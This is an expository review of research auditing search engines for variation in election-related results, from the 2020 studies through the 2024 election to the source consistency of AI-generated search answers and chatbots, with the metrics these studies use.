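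Suppose a million undecided voters each see a list of search results that makes them ten percentage points more likely to choose one of two candidates. If all the lists favour the same candidate, that candidate gains about 100,000 votes. If each list favours a candidate chosen by coin toss, the gains almost cancel out, typically leaving a net change of about 100 votes.

The cancellation depends on voters getting their lists independently. If ten servers each gave a single list to 100,000 voters, there would be only ten random draws, and the typical net change would be about 32,000 votes. How much the variation could affect an election therefore depends on its cause, which the audit could not identify.

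Ten points is almost certainly too high an estimate for the differences on Google, where two users saw mostly the same pages in a somewhat different order. Epstein and Robertson's first pages were far more one-sided, and Draws and colleagues found that slant made no difference in a balanced set of ten results. The experiments show that order can matter, but they give little reason to think shuffling a similar set of pages changes election results. The complaint about fairness between individual users does not depend on whether the overall vote changes.

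Epstein and Robertson's experiments are more relevant to Yahoo's results for Sanders. Chrome users all got the same pages at the top, so any advantage to him could not have averaged out across them. But Yahoo had under 4% of the US search market, and voters can probably recognize a candidate's own website as campaign material more easily than the experiments' participants could detect a slanted ranking.

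## Later audits, from the November 2020 election to AI-generated answers

The February run was the first of 15 data collections the team made with its bot up to May 2021. Ulloa and colleagues describe all of them and have published the bot's code for other researchers to reuse. Most of the collections were for other projects, such as studies of image search, but three from the week of the November 2020 election again covered the candidates.

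### The October repeat and the problems of scale

On 30 October 2020, four days before the general election, the team repeated the February queries on the same six engines, using 200 agents. Ulloa and colleagues report how much data this produced but do not compare the candidates, so their report does not show whether Yahoo still returned so many Sanders campaign pages or whether Trump's top results were still the least stable. None of the later election audits described below uses the data.

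The repeat could have supported only part of such a test. Google had become better at detecting the bot in Chrome, and only 30% of the Chrome agents searching Google returned text results, compared with 99% in Firefox. That leaves about five Chrome agents per query, or ten pairs, compared with over a hundred pairs in February. Yandex blocked nearly all the agents. Yahoo's data were complete, but Sanders had left the race in April, so a change in his results might have reflected only his withdrawal.

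The agents had also changed slightly. By October, Google was forcing visitors to respond to its cookie notice, so the new version of the agents accepted it. A later version also accepted Bing's. This complicates any comparison over time, because an agent that has accepted cookies is not quite the same default user as one that ignored the notice.

Yandex remained the hardest engine to audit. It limited requests for text and news searches, though not for image or video searches. The team eventually collected only the first page of results, and even then only between a third and 70% of the agents usually got through. Missing agents are a particular problem for measuring randomization. If an engine blocks some IP addresses and also uses addresses to choose results, the results from the agents that get through may be more alike than those from the full group would have been.

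From February 2021, the agents changed both search engine and query every seven minutes. With two engines and four queries, one agent working this way misses half the combinations. A second agent that starts on the other engine covers the rest, and both engines still receive each query at the same moment.

The largest collection, with 720 agents in six regions, overloaded the team's storage server. Some engines automatically corrected queries, and one changed "protesta", Spanish for protest, to "protestant".

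### Six days of news results

The February audit collected results at one time and from one city. *Novelty in News Search* (Ulloa, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2023) tracked five search engines from the morning of election day, 3 November 2020, until 9 November, two days after Pennsylvania was called for Biden, which gave him the election. Its agents searched from Oregon and Frankfurt and repeated each query every 21 minutes. The queries included "joe biden", "donald trump" and "us elections", as well as other news topics and stable subjects such as "first world war". The study covered the engines' news sections, so it does not directly retest the February audit's general web results.

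The researchers measured novelty, meaning how much of a results list an agent had never seen before for that query. They gave more weight to items near the top. In a list of N results, the item at rank r has the weight

W(r, N) = (1/N) × (1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/N)

and the novelty of the list is the sum of the weights of its new items. With 50 results, a new item in first place adds about 0.09 and one in tenth place 0.03. If every item is new, the novelty is 1.

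The table gives the average novelty for each candidate. It omits Baidu, where little changed, and Google's figure for Trump in Oregon, which the article prints as 0.26 but ranks below DuckDuckGo's 0.23.

| Engine | Biden, Oregon | Trump, Oregon | Biden, Frankfurt | Trump, Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| DuckDuckGo | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Google | 0.19 | – | 0.16 | 0.14 |
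| Yahoo | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Bing had the largest imbalance. Before the race was called, the agents searching it from Oregon had collected 3,599 different news items for Trump and 1,110 for Biden, a ratio of 3.24. DuckDuckGo's ratio was 1.99. The gap between the candidates was much smaller on Google and Yahoo, which leaned slightly toward Biden in some periods. News of Biden's victory produced a spike in his results on every engine, but the novelty of Trump's results soon rose again on Bing and DuckDuckGo.

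Bing's imbalance almost disappeared in Frankfurt. This is the best evidence that searching from Frankfurt in February could have hidden differences between candidates that American voters saw, at least in news results.

Ulloa and colleagues argue that higher novelty makes a candidate more visible and that Bing may have helped to spread Trump's messages, including his claims of fraud. The researchers estimate that American news media also covered Trump more, by a factor of about 2.5, so Bing may have mostly reflected that imbalance. Higher novelty matters mainly to people who repeat a search, because a single search returns only one list of results. The researchers also did not code whether the articles were favourable, and many new stories about Trump were presumably critical of him.

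Novelty also fails to distinguish fresh news from randomization. An engine that draws each list at random from a large stock of old articles will keep showing an agent articles it has not shown that agent before. As fewer of these remain, novelty will fall, which might account for part of the decline the researchers found after election day. Comparing agents that searched at the same moment would help distinguish the two. The study began with four agents for each combination of engine, region, browser and type of query, but could afford only one after the first day.

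### Searching for the stolen election

In *Googling the Big Lie*, de León and colleagues read the articles instead of only comparing web addresses. On 13 March 2021, 360 agents in Ohio, California and London searched the news sections of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for 11 phrases connected with the false claim that Trump lost the election because of fraud. Each engine had 40 agents in each place.

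The researchers treated randomization as noise. For each query, they kept the 20 results that recurred most often, and they cited the 2020 audit as one reason. This is a sensible way to find what an engine usually shows, but it discards any misleading article that only a few of the agents received.

Large differences between the engines remained. In Ohio, Google shared 10% of its news sites with one of the other two engines and 18% with the other. These figures count websites, so two different articles from the same newspaper were a match, and the overlap of individual pages would have been lower. Results in California and Ohio shared 90% of their sites on Google, 77% on DuckDuckGo and 57% on Bing. Some of Bing's difference between the two states could be due to chance. The article does not report a baseline, which a comparison of two groups of 20 agents within one state would have given.

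The next table covers the articles that discussed the fraud claim.

| Engine | Articles | Debunked it in detail | Denied it briefly | Mentioned it unchecked | Supported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 496 | 48% | 35% | 14% | 3% |
| DuckDuckGo | 370 | 32% | 38% | 18% | 12% |
| Bing | 216 | 25% | 45% | 24% | 6% |

A DuckDuckGo user was more likely than a Google user to see an article that endorsed a false claim about the election, which is much stronger evidence of unequal information between engines than a low Jaccard index. On Bing and DuckDuckGo, the plain query "voter fraud 2020" produced more of these articles than the slogans of the "stop the steal" movement did, and "stopthesteal" produced none.

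De León and his co-authors had expected DuckDuckGo to do worst because a 2022 audit led by Urman had found that it tended to promote older conspiracy theories such as the New World Order.

### The 2024 election

Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues (2025), in *Search engines in polarized media environment*, audited Google and Bing around the 2024 presidential election. They searched monthly from June to October and then daily from 23 October to 10 November, apart from three days lost to a technical failure. The agents used addresses in three states for the monthly searches and six for the daily ones, whereas the February 2020 audit was a single snapshot taken from outside the United States. The 2024 audit covered only the first page of results.

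To keep randomization from distorting the results, 20 agents in each location entered the same query at the same time, and the statistical models allowed for differences between agents. The main analysis compares the political leaning of the news sources, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and does not report how much the agents' results differed.

On this measure, Google and Bing were fairly similar. About half of the news sources on both leaned left and between 15% and 35% leaned right, whichever party the query was about. Queries about Republicans produced more right-leaning sources on both engines. Queries about Democrats raised the share of left-leaning sources on Bing in both the monthly and the daily searches, but in Google's ordinary results they did so only in the monthly ones.

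The study did not measure how many pages Google and Bing had in common, so it cannot show whether the low overlap of 2020 persisted. It suggests that two engines can have a similar political balance even if they link to different pages. Makhortykh and colleagues point out that an article from a left-leaning source is not necessarily pro-Democratic, and they did not analyse the content of the pages.

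Google's news box, which appeared above the ordinary results, was far less steady. On 3 November, left-leaning sources were 13.5 percentage points more common for Democratic queries than for Republican ones, but the next day they were 17.8 points less common. An audit of the box on either day alone would have been misleading, and the same could be true of any single-day finding about a candidate, including Yahoo's apparent preference for Sanders.

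*Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (Perreault, Lee and colleagues, 2024) focused on the voter's location. The study collected 3.45 million pages of Google results for 786 American locations during the 2022 midterms, using popular queries and phrases that voters had supplied. When a state, county or local government website appeared, it served the wrong area 71% of the time. The correct websites usually ranked higher, which probably limited the harm. Searching for a candidate's name from Frankfurt could not have revealed this problem, which may matter more to someone trying to find a polling place than changes in the order of news stories.

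In *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), Damião, Reis and colleagues used bots with different locations, languages and browsing histories to send simultaneous queries about the Israel-Palestine conflict to Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. They reported that browsing history affected the results, most clearly on Google and DuckDuckGo. But DuckDuckGo's results varied widely even between identical users in 2020, so differences between bots there count as personalization only after the variation between identical users is subtracted, as in Hannák's audits.

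### What other researchers took from the paper

The 2020 audit's acknowledged influence is mostly on later work by the same team. Its three authors all worked on the novelty and Big Lie studies, and Makhortykh led the one on 2024. The novelty study cites the 2020 audit for the low overlap between engines. The 2024 study cites it for the dominance of news organizations on Google and for uneven numbers of campaign websites on Bing, although the 2020 audit's most striking example of such unevenness was on Yahoo. Both studies cite the team's coronavirus study, rather than the 2020 audit, for randomization.

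*WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 audits of online platforms, 78 of which examined search. Google Search featured in 67 of the 176, Bing in 16, DuckDuckGo in 10, Yandex in 9, Yahoo in 8 and Baidu in 4, so comparing all six was still unusual years later. The review sorts audits into nine specific problems, including personalization, filter bubbles and harmful content, but not variation between identical users. Researchers had mostly come to treat randomization as something to control for, as Hannák had treated noise in 2013. They began studying it in its own right again when search engines introduced AI-generated answers.

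### When the engine writes the answer

A generative search engine retrieves web pages and uses a language model to write a reply from them. Google puts such a reply, called an AI Overview, above its ordinary results. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025 and compared the overviews with the ordinary results and with answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. The average Jaccard index was 0.18 between the overviews' sources and the ordinary results, and 0.11 between the overviews and Gemini. An overview's sources may now have about as little in common with the results below them as Google's results had with Bing's in 2020, when the two engines scored 0.13 for "us elections".

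Grossman and colleagues also ran queries twice and found the overviews less consistent than the ordinary results. Other studies of overviews left longer gaps between searches. According to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), Kirsten and colleagues found that overviews kept 18% of their pages over two months, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) analysed 55,393 searches for 32,608 distinct queries, and a query that came up again on a later day generally got a different answer or different sources. Over gaps this long, changes to the web may explain some of the difference.

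*Don't Measure Once* (2026) is closer in design to the simultaneous searches of 2020. It compares answers to the same prompt within 24 hours on Google's AI Mode, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. The average Jaccard index for their sources was between 0.32 and 0.43, about the same as for answers from one day to the next. Two lists of ten sources with that much overlap would share five or six. In 2020, two Google users searching for "us elections" shared more than nine of their top ten results.

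Reddit's search tool, Reddit Answers, generates replies from users' posts. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked it 10,000 questions three times each, with about five hours between runs. They drew half the questions from large communities and half from smaller ones.

| Agreement between runs | Large communities | Smaller communities |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of runs with identical sources | 41.8% | 24.6% |
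| Questions with identical sources in all three runs | 27.2% | 11.6% |
| Median Jaccard index of sources | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Near-identical text when sources were identical | 89.6% | 74.8% |

The medians don't show that two runs tended to use either exactly the same posts or quite different ones. In large communities, the pairs that differed had a median index of only 0.26. The averages from 2020 could not show this kind of distribution either. When the sources matched, the tool usually wrote almost the same answer, and when they differed it almost never did, so most of the variation came from retrieving the posts. New posts and votes during the five hours between runs may account for some of it.

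Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) repeated their queries far more often in *Ask Again*. In July 2026, they gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 prompts that call for a list, such as a request for board games. They ran each prompt 50 times on each engine for both Germany and the United States, producing 60,000 responses. The lists in two answers from the same engine had an average Jaccard index of 0.60, and their first items differed 32% of the time.

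To separate the effect of the engine from the effect of chance, the researchers calculated an "engine penalty":

P = ½(s_AA + s_BB) − s_AB

Here s_AA and s_BB are the average similarities between repeated answers from engine A and from engine B, and s_AB is the average similarity between an answer from A and one from B. A penalty of zero means switching engines changes the answer no more than asking the same engine again. The average penalty was 0.18, measured by RBO.

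Applying the formula to the 2020 figures for Google and Bing gives a much larger penalty. For "us elections", RBO was 0.79 between Google users, 0.91 between Bing users and 0.09 across the two engines, so the penalty is the within-engine average of 0.85 minus 0.09, or 0.76. The two studies used slightly different versions of RBO, and the 2020 audit counted every web address separately, whereas two chatbots can recommend the same board game after reading different websites. Still, the choice of engine affected results far more than chance did in 2020, and chance matters much more relative to that choice in these generated lists.

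Some differences between engines, however, are completely consistent. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini listed Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never included it.

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues could also test whether changes during the collection explained the variation, which the 2020 team had to leave open. They found that such changes do not explain it, because answers minutes apart were no more alike than answers further apart. Retrieval explains less of the variation in ChatGPT's lists than it does on Reddit, because the lists still differed somewhat when ChatGPT had used the same search query and cited the same websites. The researchers cannot tell how much of the rest comes from the language model and how much from company experiments or from sending requests to different versions of a system. They cite a 2022 paper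 by Urman and co-authors as one of five sources on the instability of ordinary search results.

Their study also shows that when two items appear in first place almost equally often, eight runs identify the more frequent one only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time. The 16 or so agents per group in 2020 were enough to show that lists varied, but often too few to establish which of two such items an engine put first more often.

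Comparing web addresses is the main part of the 2020 design that does not carry over to AI-generated answers, because two answers can make the same point in different words. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues had a language model extract the items from each answer and merge different names for the same thing. This works for board games but less well for an explanation of a candidate's policies. Goyal and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how closely the lists aligned. Repeated answers scored about 0.9, while answers to different questions from the same community scored about 0.33 for the large communities. But two answers can score high because they cover the same subject, even if one endorses a claim and the other rejects it.

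That limitation is serious for elections. Grossman and colleagues found an overview for 93.8% of their political queries, and a third of the overviews they examined for sensitive queries took a stance. An auditor would need to check whether voters who ask the same question get the same stance, and neither shared sources nor similar wording can establish that.
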